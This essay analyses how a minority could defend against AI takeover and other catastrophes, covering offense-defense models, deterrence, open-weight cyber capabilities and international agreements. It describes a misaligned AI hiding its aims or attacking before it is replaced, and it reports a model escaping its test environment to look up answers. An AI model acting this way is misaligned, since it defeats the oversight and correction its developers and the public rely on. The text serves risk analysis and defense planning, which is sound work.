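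*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes a slow and a fast way for a misaligned AI system to seek power. In the slow version, companies and governments come to depend on the system while it hides its aims, and it attacks only when it is strong enough to win. In the fast version, a system no stronger than its human opponents attacks soon after its makers build it. Its chances are poor, but it attacks anyway because it expects its makers to replace it within months. Defenders in the fast version face a weaker enemy but have less time to prepare.

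### What aligned systems have in their favour

If most developers align their systems, the defenders will start with most of the world's computing power. Otto and SammyDMartin add that the defenders may have legal access to money, staff and communication channels, as well as public trust and help from the authorities. An escaped system would have to steal these things or trick people into providing them.

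The defenders can also act before anyone attacks. They can use their AI to repair software, detect new diseases early and protect power stations, so that a system would have to be more powerful to take over. Otto and SammyDMartin think this could delay the point at which a takeover becomes possible, or prevent that point from ever arriving. They are less hopeful about having aligned systems fill every profitable role in the economy so that a misaligned one can't make money. Law-abiding systems can't fill the illegal roles, and a takeover might not need much money.

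Much then depends on how fast each side grows. One view is that whatever lets an attacker's resources multiply will do the same for the defender's. If the group and the misaligned system both double their resources every month, the group keeps its hundredfold advantage and stays safe as long as k is at most 100. The opposing view is that the least scrupulous side will be the first to grow as fast as it can, because decent people will hesitate to cover the countryside with factories. If the group's resources double only every two months, the system in the earlier example overtakes its defences in just under nine months. There is little evidence for either view, since no economy has ever grown this fast.

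Having many AI systems in the world might help. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the world with many, but acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in long wars between AI systems.

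Whether many superintelligences are safer than one depends on how likely each misaligned system is to destroy humanity. Suppose there are 100 superintelligences, 90 of them misaligned, and each misaligned one has a 1% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of survival is then 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, which is four times the chance with a single system. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of survival falls to 1%. Many systems and a single system are equally dangerous when each misaligned one has about a 2.5% chance.

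### Is human survival cheap?

An AI system that serves people has to keep them alive, a constraint that a misaligned rival doesn't share. In 2025, a debate about gradual disempowerment included the question of how much of a handicap this is. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of the economy and government step by step, without an attack.

One participant imagined two teams of humans and AI systems. In team A, the humans ask their AI only to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. In team B, they add the condition that humans must stay in charge. The participant predicted that if only the more powerful team survived, it would be team A, but its humans would no longer run it.

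The reply was that the condition barely hinders team B once people have solved alignment, because its AI can seek power exactly as A's does and still leave the long-run decisions to humans. Keeping humans alive is also cheap, since feeding everyone in the world costs about 1% of GDP. That is around 40 cents per person per day, which buys little more than grain. At the $2 a day used earlier for emergency food, the share would be 5%, and it would shrink as AI grew the economy.

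Critics answered that survival could still be expensive during the transition, before that growth arrives. The land and energy that support a person might instead run AI systems that do far more valuable work. One critic compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first employs a human for $5,000 and five automated workers for the other $5,000, while the second employs ten automated workers. Investors would choose the second, which could then lower its prices and drive the first out of business. The defender of cheap survival agreed that most people might lose their jobs but said they didn't need jobs to survive. Even if only a few humans kept control, they could feed everyone else cheaply.

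The critic then applied the same argument to countries, saying that a country that supports its people might lose to one that spends everything on power. In a simple model, two countries start out equal and grow by reinvesting whatever they don't consume. One consumes nothing, and the other uses a fixed amount to feed its people, even as its economy grows. If food takes 1% of its income at the start, it ends up 1% smaller than its rival, and if food takes 5%, it ends up 5% smaller, which is tolerable. But households and governments now consume roughly three quarters of what the world produces. In this model, a country that insisted on its present standard of living from the first day would end up a quarter of its rival's size. The critic is therefore right about comfort during the transition, but the argument that survival takes few resources holds if people are willing to live poorly for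 a while.

Solving alignment may be a greater burden than providing food. In another version of the example, company B wants its human owners to keep control and company A doesn't care. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead in the race, and the leader takes everything. If alignment is already solved, B wins about half the time. If it isn't, B might pause for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in two sixths of cases, so its chance of winning with an aligned system is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

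The participants disagreed about whether B suffers such a loss once or repeatedly. A single loss of 10% leaves B with 90% of A's power for good. A loss of 1% every week leaves it with 59% after a year and 35% after two. The critic expected the losses to continue, because careful people would have to check each new system thoroughly even if it was aligned, and their rivals could skip the check.

The person who argued that keeping humans alive would take few resources also thought it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition, even if alignment were not a problem. Bioweapons might cause many of the deaths. The 1% therefore covers only feeding people whom nobody is trying to kill, and a group that wants its own members to be among the survivors must also spend resources on protecting them.

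### Defenders who have to obey the law

Otto and SammyDMartin expect an intent-aligned system to stay within the law because its owners are legally responsible for what it does. A misaligned system, by contrast, can break into servers and spend money from hacked accounts. Otto and SammyDMartin compare five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

| Form | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
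| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Has few rights on anyone else's servers |
| Police | Stop a system that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and can act only on the state's territory |
| Army | Act abroad | Other countries may regard this as an act of war |
| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Whatever the constitution allows a government to do | People may not accept it |

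If the minority consists of firms, it can use only the first row. A few allied states could use the others, but mostly within their own borders. The misaligned system's owner might welcome their help, since the system isn't obeying its owner either. But the owner might not believe the system is dangerous, or might want it to take over. If the system could gain power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

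The law can allow a government to act on private computers without first asking their owners, as when a court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of mail servers in the United States in April 2021. Governments could prepare similar powers for AI emergencies. But the 2021 order covered only servers in the United States, and the hackers had already had access to some of them for weeks.

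### When one victory is enough

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, expecting one to catch what another misses. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that this fails if attack beats defence in just one domain, such as biology or hacking, and victory there is enough for a takeover. They call this the single domain theorem. They judge that biology now strongly favours attackers and that computer security moderately favours them. They are unsure about persuasion and the economy, think physical defence depends on the circumstances, and describe all these judgements as speculative.

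Extra layers of defense make an attack less likely to succeed, as in Lohn's formula, but extra domains to defend make it more likely. If an attacker needs to win in only one of five domains, a defender with a 90% chance of holding each has only a 59% chance of holding all five. Raising four of those chances to 99.9% brings the overall chance to just under 90%. Further spending on those four cannot raise it above 90%, because the weakest domain limits the defender's protection, as the lowest dike does on Anarchia.

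The theorem is true by definition, because a victory sufficient for takeover is a takeover. But people can dispute whether victory in any single domain is sufficient. Suppose a misaligned system releases a disease that kills a third of humanity. The survivors would still have armies, power stations and AI systems of their own, and until the attacker had robots, it would need people to repair the machines it runs on. Its success in biology would therefore not amount to a takeover. A system indifferent to its own destruction would be more dangerous, because it wouldn't need to hold what it attacks.

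The theorem therefore applies only if the victory is decisive before anyone can respond. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of that race. The first AI system able to attack needs a time AT to prepare its attack. A second system reaches the same stage after a lag LT, and then needs a time DT to prepare its defence. The attacker wins if

AT < LT + DT

If the lag is about 60 days, the attack takes about 6 days and the defence takes about 3, the attacker almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, the defence is ready in time with a probability of about 99.7%. The time a system takes to become this capable drops out of the inequality because they assume it is the same for both sides. They provisionally think the defence and the lag will each last longer than the attack, and either would be enough for the attacker to win.

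The model defines an attack as something that permanently removes the power of anyone who hasn't prepared a defence. The single domain theorem needs this assumption, because a faster attacker might still lose if the victims of a first attack could recover and strike back.

The group's own AI may also come first. If it is 90 days ahead of the misaligned one, the group's defence is ready in time as long as it takes less than 90 days longer to prepare than the attack. A rich group may therefore gain more from being early than from being large, if it uses the 90 days to prepare its defence. The defence protects only the people it covers, unless the group shares it with others.

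### The attacker's dilemma

In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying. She survived, and the IRA said it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security experts call this the defender's dilemma.

By contrast, an intruder who has to stay hidden risks being noticed at every step of a long attack, and the defender needs to notice only once. Richard Bejtlich, a computer security writer, called this the intruder's dilemma in 2009 and added that bigger incidents are more likely to be noticed. If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, they have a 64% chance of noticing a 20-step attack.

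In 2026 some people working on AI governance suggested creating such a dilemma deliberately, so that attacking doesn't pay even without a world government. Let G be what an attacker gains from success, C what it loses if the defenders catch it, and q the chance that they do. Attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) · G > q · C

which means that q must be less than G / (G + C). If G and C are equal, a 64% chance of exposure is enough to deter the attack. Conspiracies among people are especially risky, since any member may talk. Defenders can also keep quiet about how much they are able to detect, which leaves the attacker guessing.

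One objection is that superintelligence would break the assumptions behind this dilemma, which are that defenders can survive an attack, punish whoever is responsible, and watch everywhere an attacker could prepare. A superintelligence might invent weapons nobody had planned for and build them where nobody was looking. It would need no human accomplices who might talk. The objector thought the dilemma might still hold for weaker systems, and that those systems could help their owners enforce an agreement not to build anything stronger.

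Deterrence can fail with much weaker systems too. If a system expects its makers to replace it in a few months anyway, it loses little if they catch it, so C is close to zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Detection still helps, because defenders can stop an attack they couldn't deter. Generous and colleagues recommend close monitoring, studying rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks, and having trained teams and resources in place beforehand. They also warn that developers now train AI on public discussions of how to detect malicious behaviour, which they liken to handing an enemy the war plans.

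### How many sources there are

The discussion so far has mostly assumed one misaligned system, but the danger grows with the number of developers who could release one. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantial companies that offer closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Many more publish open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among developers that have released weights, and Amazon published a large model on 1 December. Together with the four closed-model companies, that makes about ten organizations, close to the number of governments with nuclear weapons.

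But even with only ten developers, thousands of people may use their models without supervision. A developer can monitor how customers use a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and they can train it further for their own purposes. If 1,000 groups each run a modified version, and each version has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5%. As with the 100 groups in the earlier example, a flaw shared by every version would lower the total risk, but a group that fixed only its own copy would be no safer.

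Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking, at 6–7 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers prepare for the questions they can see.

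These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A group that owns one of these laboratories, or has early access to its models, gets somewhat longer to prepare. For everyone else, the lag is roughly the time between seeing a dangerous ability and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

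When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Robert Wiblin said on his podcast that it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the same level when its weights came out in August. The early evidence was fairly reassuring, as more than a month later he saw little public sign that much had changed. A rush of critical software flaws and some large thefts followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly held to his view that open weights speed up an existing problem instead of creating a new kind of disaster, but he said he was nervous about it.

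One reason for the delay is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to bring victims to the site. All this is good evidence that a capable open-weight model doesn't immediately cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about a misaligned system that carries out every step by itself.

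Governments have not stopped developers from releasing open-weight AI models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. A US ban would have left Chinese developers free to release theirs, and Generous and colleagues write that "we cannot control what is released by foreign nations".

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Outsiders depend on developers' choices that they have no part in. In July 2026, for example, one of those developers, the Chinese company Moonshot, released the open-weight model Kimi K3. British and American government institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and looked up the answers to the test online.

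For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
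| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts don't make the model aligned, but they leave a misaligned or misused copy less skilled. Moonshot also seems to have given up little by making them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of general coding, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka's comparison ranked it as the best open-weight model in the world on 3 December, about three months behind the best closed models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it unusual for a company to describe such a reduction so frankly when launching a product.

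Even so, the released model solves well over twice as many of the tasks as K3 did. Much of the skill that makes a model good at repairing software also makes it good at breaking into it, so a developer can't remove all of the danger by leaving out material about attacks.

Moonshot's restraint prevents harm at the source and benefits everyone who uses a computer. The size of the benefit depends on other developers, because an attacker can download whichever open model is best at hacking. That is now DeepSeek's model, which scores 85.7%, but it would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro at 90.5% if Moonshot hadn't cut its hacking ability. Moonshot lowered its model's score by 9.5 percentage points, while the best score among models that anyone can download fell by only 4.8. The cuts would have had a larger effect if DeepSeek had made similar ones. Their benefit will disappear if any developer publishes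 a model that scores 90.5%, which could happen soon because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

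## What a minority can secure by spending on defense

The 10% group can't order DeepSeek to copy Moonshot's cuts, but it can spend some of its income of about $12 trillion a year on shielding itself, on protection that everyone shares, or on stopping others from causing a catastrophe.

| Way to spend | Works when | Leaves the group exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding itself | A barrier can stop the harm, and the members live behind it | Harm that arrives through suppliers, customers and neighbours |
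| Paying for everyone | The protection is worth more to the group than it costs, and nobody can block it | Countries and people that refuse to take part |
| Stopping others | The others are few, visible and have something to lose | Accidents, and people who accept their own destruction |

### Paying the whole bill

Suppose a programme of laboratory inspections and disease monitoring costs 0.1% of the world's income, or about $120 billion a year. If no one else contributes, the group pays 1% of its own income. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost the group half its income for ten years, or five years' income in total. The programme is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, even before counting the lives it saves.

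| Payer's share of world income | Cost as a share of its own income | Cut in yearly risk needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 10% | 2 points |
| 0.1% | 100% | 20 points |

Buying respirators for its members takes about the same fraction of a group's income whether the group is large or small, but prevention for the whole world takes a smaller fraction of a larger group's income. A group with a larger share of the world's resources can therefore afford more worldwide prevention programmes.

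A group that pays alone will still tend to buy too little. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained this in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which share whatever defense either buys. In the following example, each unit of defense costs 10, and Little Atlantis values each unit half as much as Big Atlantis does.

| Unit of defence | Value to Big Atlantis | Value to Little Atlantis | Combined value |
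|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy three units of defense and Little Atlantis one. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys three, and Little Atlantis buys none because a fourth unit would be worth only 4 to it, less than it costs. Neither country will buy the fourth unit, although it would be worth 12 to the two together, more than it costs. Big Atlantis therefore pays for all the defense, and the alliance has one unit fewer than would be best for them jointly.

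Olson and Zeckhauser found roughly this pattern in NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The fit is loose. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 members they compared but spent 7.7%. It was, however, fighting colonial wars in Africa, which its allies had little reason to pay for.

They also described an exception. When people feel gravely threatened, they may spend everything they save through an ally's efforts on more defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilization gave it more and more help. Free riding may therefore be weaker against a danger as obvious as a world war than in pandemic prevention, which has to be funded in years when there is no pandemic.

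The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that one country, or a few, can supply a global public good when it depends on a single best effort (the "best shot" rule from earlier sections). In his example, the United States would gain so much from deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth that it would pay for the whole mission itself. In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened that asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The test cost about $325 million, nearly all of it American money, and showed every country that the method can work.

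### The price of ending smallpox

Smallpox eradication is a public good that paid for itself. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case was in Somalia ten years later. The campaign cost about $300 million. Foreign donors paid roughly $100 million of this, and the countries that still had the disease paid the rest.

The United States had its last smallpox case in 1949, but it was still spending about $150 million a year on vaccinating people, treating the vaccine's side effects and checking travellers. Eradication made this spending unnecessary, and one year's savings were worth more than all the foreign aid the eradication campaign ever received. Barrett calculated that the benefits to the world were well over 100 times the costs, and concluded that the United States would have gained even if it had paid the full cost itself.

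Governments nevertheless hesitated. The World Health Assembly approved the campaign's budget in 1966 with only two votes to spare, and the campaign was often short of money. Free riding delayed it, even though it was good value and a single rich country could have paid for it alone.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognize, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years. Even so, eradication left the virus in laboratories. In 1978 it killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The world still needs to guard the two laboratories that officially keep the virus.

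### When money has to buy consent

Eradication fails if the disease survives in one country, so every government has to cooperate. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating against polio after religious and political leaders claimed the vaccine made girls infertile. The Nigerian strain spread to about 20 countries that had been free of polio. Money alone could not have settled this dispute, because the leaders did not trust the people offering the vaccine. The last holdout, Kano, resumed vaccination in 2004 with doses made in Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population.

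Other holdouts will join if they are paid. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but China and India stayed out at first because they expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the richer members created a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries switch, and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

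A deal is harder to reach when there are many holdouts. In the earlier example with 100 groups, a minority that has made its own ten groups safe has about a 40% chance of getting through the decade. Persuading the other 90 to become safe too would raise its chance to 100%, a gain of about 60 percentage points. Once 89 have agreed, the last group's consent is worth one point, because that group alone still poses a 1% risk. If each of the 90 waits to be last and demands what one point is worth to the minority, the minority would have to pay for 90 points to gain 60, and the deal would collapse.

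The minority could offer every group the same lower payment and refuse to negotiate. That works only if the others believe it would walk away, which is hard to believe when its survival depends on the deal. Under a pure weakest-link rule, the last holdout could demand almost the entire gain.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to a threat: they would stop trading in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that didn't join would lose some of its customers and suppliers. A minority can make a similar threat only if it sells something the holdouts need and can't easily get elsewhere. The Netherlands has about 1% of the world's income, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. That gives the Dutch government more influence over who can build large AI systems than its income would suggest.

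### Precautions among careless partners

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to the judges who convicted one of the bombers, the suitcase containing the bomb began its journey on another airline in Malta, changed planes in Frankfurt, and reached the Pan Am jet in London. An airline that screened only the bags of passengers who began their journeys with it could not have stopped that suitcase.

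Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) uses an example of two airlines to show why one party's precautions are worth less when harm can still arrive through others. Each airline would lose 1,000 if a bomb went off on one of its planes. An airline that takes no precautions has a 10% chance of letting a bomb onto its own plane and a separate 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Precautions cost 95 and remove both dangers, but they don't catch bombs that the other airline passes on.

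Precautions cost an airline 95. If its partner is careful, they cut the airline's risk from 10% to zero and save it 100 on average, so they are worth buying. If its partner is careless, they cut the risk from 19% to 10% and save only 90, so they aren't. Both airlines may therefore stay careless and lose 190 each on average, although each would be better off if both paid for precautions.

In a larger network, each careless partner reduces the value of precautions by a further tenth, so with nine careless partners they are worth only 39. But each partner that becomes careful raises their value, and Kunreuther and Heal showed that a few firms taking precautions can lead all the rest to do the same. If there are ten airlines and precautions cost 60, an airline will buy them when no more than four of its partners are careless, since they are then worth at least 66. Once five airlines become careful,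 each of the other five has only four careless partners and will buy precautions without being paid to.

A minority may need to pay only one large actor. Imagine an industry with five small airlines and a large one that transfers so many bags that it is as dangerous to its partners as five small ones. If the large airline takes precautions, all the small ones will follow. It might hesitate to go first, because precautions cost 60 and are worth only 59 to it while the others are careless. A minority that paid it slightly more than 1 would get the entire industry to take precautions, which costs far less than buying every group's consent separately.

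Tipping works only on people who would suffer from their own carelessness. It does not affect the apocalyptic residual, and it has little effect on a company that expects others to bear nearly all the harm. A firm that owns $10 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage, so it may treat the danger as a thousandth of its true size.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve System economists Nagaraj and Lee apply similar reasoning to banks that use AI agents. They conclude that firms linked by contagion spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far one firm's failure would spread. They also warn that adding more agents doesn't spread the risk if they all share a foundation model, because one flaw can affect them all. A minority whose defences run on the same AI model as everyone else's would have the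 same problem. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

### Do shielded people stop paying for prevention?

A vaccine protects a person from infection whoever it comes from, so it is more valuable the more careless the neighbours are. A good defense against a catastrophe works the same way, which raises the worry that protected people will stop caring whether anyone prevents the catastrophe.

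Suppose a prevention programme costs the group 1% of its income and would be worth 3% if the group had no shield. A shield that stops half of the harm reduces the programme's value to 1.5%, so the group still has reason to pay for it. A selfish group would drop the programme once the shield stops more than two-thirds of the harm. At 90%, for example, the programme is worth only 0.3%. Everyone outside the shield would then lose a programme they had not paid for.

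The worry has some historical support. Cholera killed more than 10,000 Londoners in 1853 and 1854, many of them poor, but the city still did not get the sewers it needed. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames became unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament, and members took 18 days to pass a law to pay for new sewers. The smell was not the only reason, since cholera had built up the case for sewers over many years, but the timing suggests that the legislators' own suffering mattered.

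In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz argued that people who protect themselves from pollution with bottled water and organic food feel less urgency about cleaning up the environment for everyone. This is plausible, but it is hard to separate the effect of buying these products from the existing attitudes of the people who buy them.

In a 2015 experiment by Amanda Carrico and colleagues, people who learned about ways to adapt to a warmer climate did not become less willing to support cuts in emissions. But the participants had only read about adaptation, so the result is weak evidence about a group that has already spent billions on its own safety.

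With smallpox, however, being well protected gave the United States a reason to fund eradication, because the protection cost $150 million a year and eradication would make it unnecessary. The country ended routine vaccination in 1972, before the eradication campaign had finished. A group's motive for prevention may thus depend on how much its protection costs to maintain. A closed border or a yearly vaccination campaign is expensive to maintain, so a group that relies on one gains from removing the threat. Prevention saves less for a group with a bunker, which costs much less to maintain once built.

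Rivalry could further weaken the motive to prevent global catastrophes. RAND, an American research organization, suggests that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are even modestly more resilient than the winners. It adds that resilience matters more strategically as AI harms become more severe and spread more easily. A government that took this view might see a disaster abroad partly as an opportunity. None of this evidence directly measures how much shielded elites spend on preventing global catastrophes. It supports moderate worry about groups with cheap, very effective protection and much less worry about groups whose protection is expensive or incomplete.

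### Deterring other states

A group can protect itself by threatening to punish an attacker instead of blocking the attack, and this doesn't require a large share of resources. North Korea has well under 0.1% of the world's income, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous for countries hundreds of times richer. The weapons did not protect it from disease. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, and in May 2022 it announced an outbreak of Covid-19.

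Punishment deters only people who expect to be identified and have something to lose. It therefore fails against accidents, epidemics that nobody can trace to a source, and attackers who accept their own destruction. In a 2002 RAND study of terrorism, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins pointed out that even fanatical groups rely on people who are not fanatics, such as financiers, suppliers and officials who tolerate them. Governments can deter many of these people, which makes an attack harder to organize, though it does less against a lone attacker who needs no help.

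In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that looked likely to give a rival overwhelming power or to escape its makers' control. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* explains that the three expect great powers to carry out such sabotage out of fear for their own survival, using cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

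*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of such measures, from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a rival's model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might make countries police themselves. This is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Governments could improve both abilities, for instance by letting rivals inspect their data centres.

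Critics doubt that either condition holds today. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal needs. Mistakes would be common even with fairly good spying. Suppose there are ten large AI projects and one is dangerous. If spies recognize a dangerous project 80% of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless one 10% of the time, they will raise an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones. If each alarm led to sabotage, more than half of the sabotage would hit harmless projects, whose owners might retaliate.

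MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that there has to be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before the AI becomes too capable, and that interrupting it has to prevent anything more capable from following. If the last steps take only a few weeks inside a data centre, spies may find out too late.

Others question whether anyone would carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could strike hard enough without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

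*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who hasn't heard of it. It also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will let smaller projects build the same systems. If the computing power needed for a given system fell by two-thirds every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years and would be much easier to hide. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race to advanced AI also raises the risk of escalation.

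*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whatever critics think, and the useful question is how to make those threats stabilizing. This is a strong answer to people who would prefer a world without sabotage, but it doesn't answer the objection that the sabotage might fail.

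A small state can sometimes stop a project by force. In 1981 Israel, with well under 1% of the world's income, destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a single air raid. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to make material for a bomb, so the raid did not end the danger. Sabotage of AI also works best against one large, fixed and visible target. Once developers have published a model's weights and thousands of people have copied them, there is no single building to attack.

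*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. The idea comes from Cold War weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missile submarines. A country that knows it can recover also has less reason to panic when a rival seems to be ahead. But resilience against sabotage protects reckless projects as well as careful ones, so it weakens the threat that mutual sabotage depends on.

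### Making defence cheaper for everyone

Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed a less confrontational approach called d/acc, in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He urged people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as sturdier infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security, and tools that help people recognize false information. He also wanted these defences to work without a central authority.

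This approach appeals to a minority mainly because it doesn't require anyone's consent. Anyone who wants cleaner air can buy a cheap air filter, whereas a treaty fails if an important country refuses to sign. The filter's design is a best-shot good, meaning that one payer can supply it to the world, and each buyer then pays for their own filters.

Research of this kind can pay for itself. Cleaning the air in shared buildings would cost the 10% group about $82 billion at $100 per person. If research halved the price, the group would save $41 billion on its own equipment, so any successful project that cost less than that would be worthwhile even if the group gave the design away. The other nine-tenths of the world could save about $370 billion. As more of them bought the equipment, fewer infected travellers would reach the group's borders.

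The plan works only if a defence exists. No affordable equipment would stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the soil, or protect a large city from a nuclear attack. Many tools, such as AI systems that find software flaws, also help attackers as well as defenders. And as in an earlier example, a wall against one enemy can make it safer for another to attack.

Buterin proposes prevention at the source as well as defense. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, and would stop working without it. This would give defenders more time, but it needs the consent of the countries that make and own the chips.

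### What the Paris Call asks of its signers

Agreements are the usual way to get such consent. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders and AI companies that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) declares that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. A minority that pays for its own defences can't manage them all alone either.

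Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the commitments in full. Most include wording that limits what a signer must do.

| Subject | What signers promise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of a model | Developers disclose its abilities, limitations and known risks | No common level of risk at which they must stop |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
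| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut a model down, including during training | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Safety standards | Signers ensure strict compliance | National authorities must first set or recognize the standards |
| Serious incidents | Signers share information and warnings | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Large-scale damage | Governments recognize that the law should say who is accountable | No commitment to pass such a law |
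| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential ways to raise concerns | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds |

Signers also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, and to create a public collection of testing methods. These would be public goods, since a developer that never signed could use the tests too.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which could cause an accident before any customer sees them. It can't cover open-weight models after their release. The text says that people can strip the safeguards out of such models and that developers should address this without losing the benefits of openness, but it doesn't say how.

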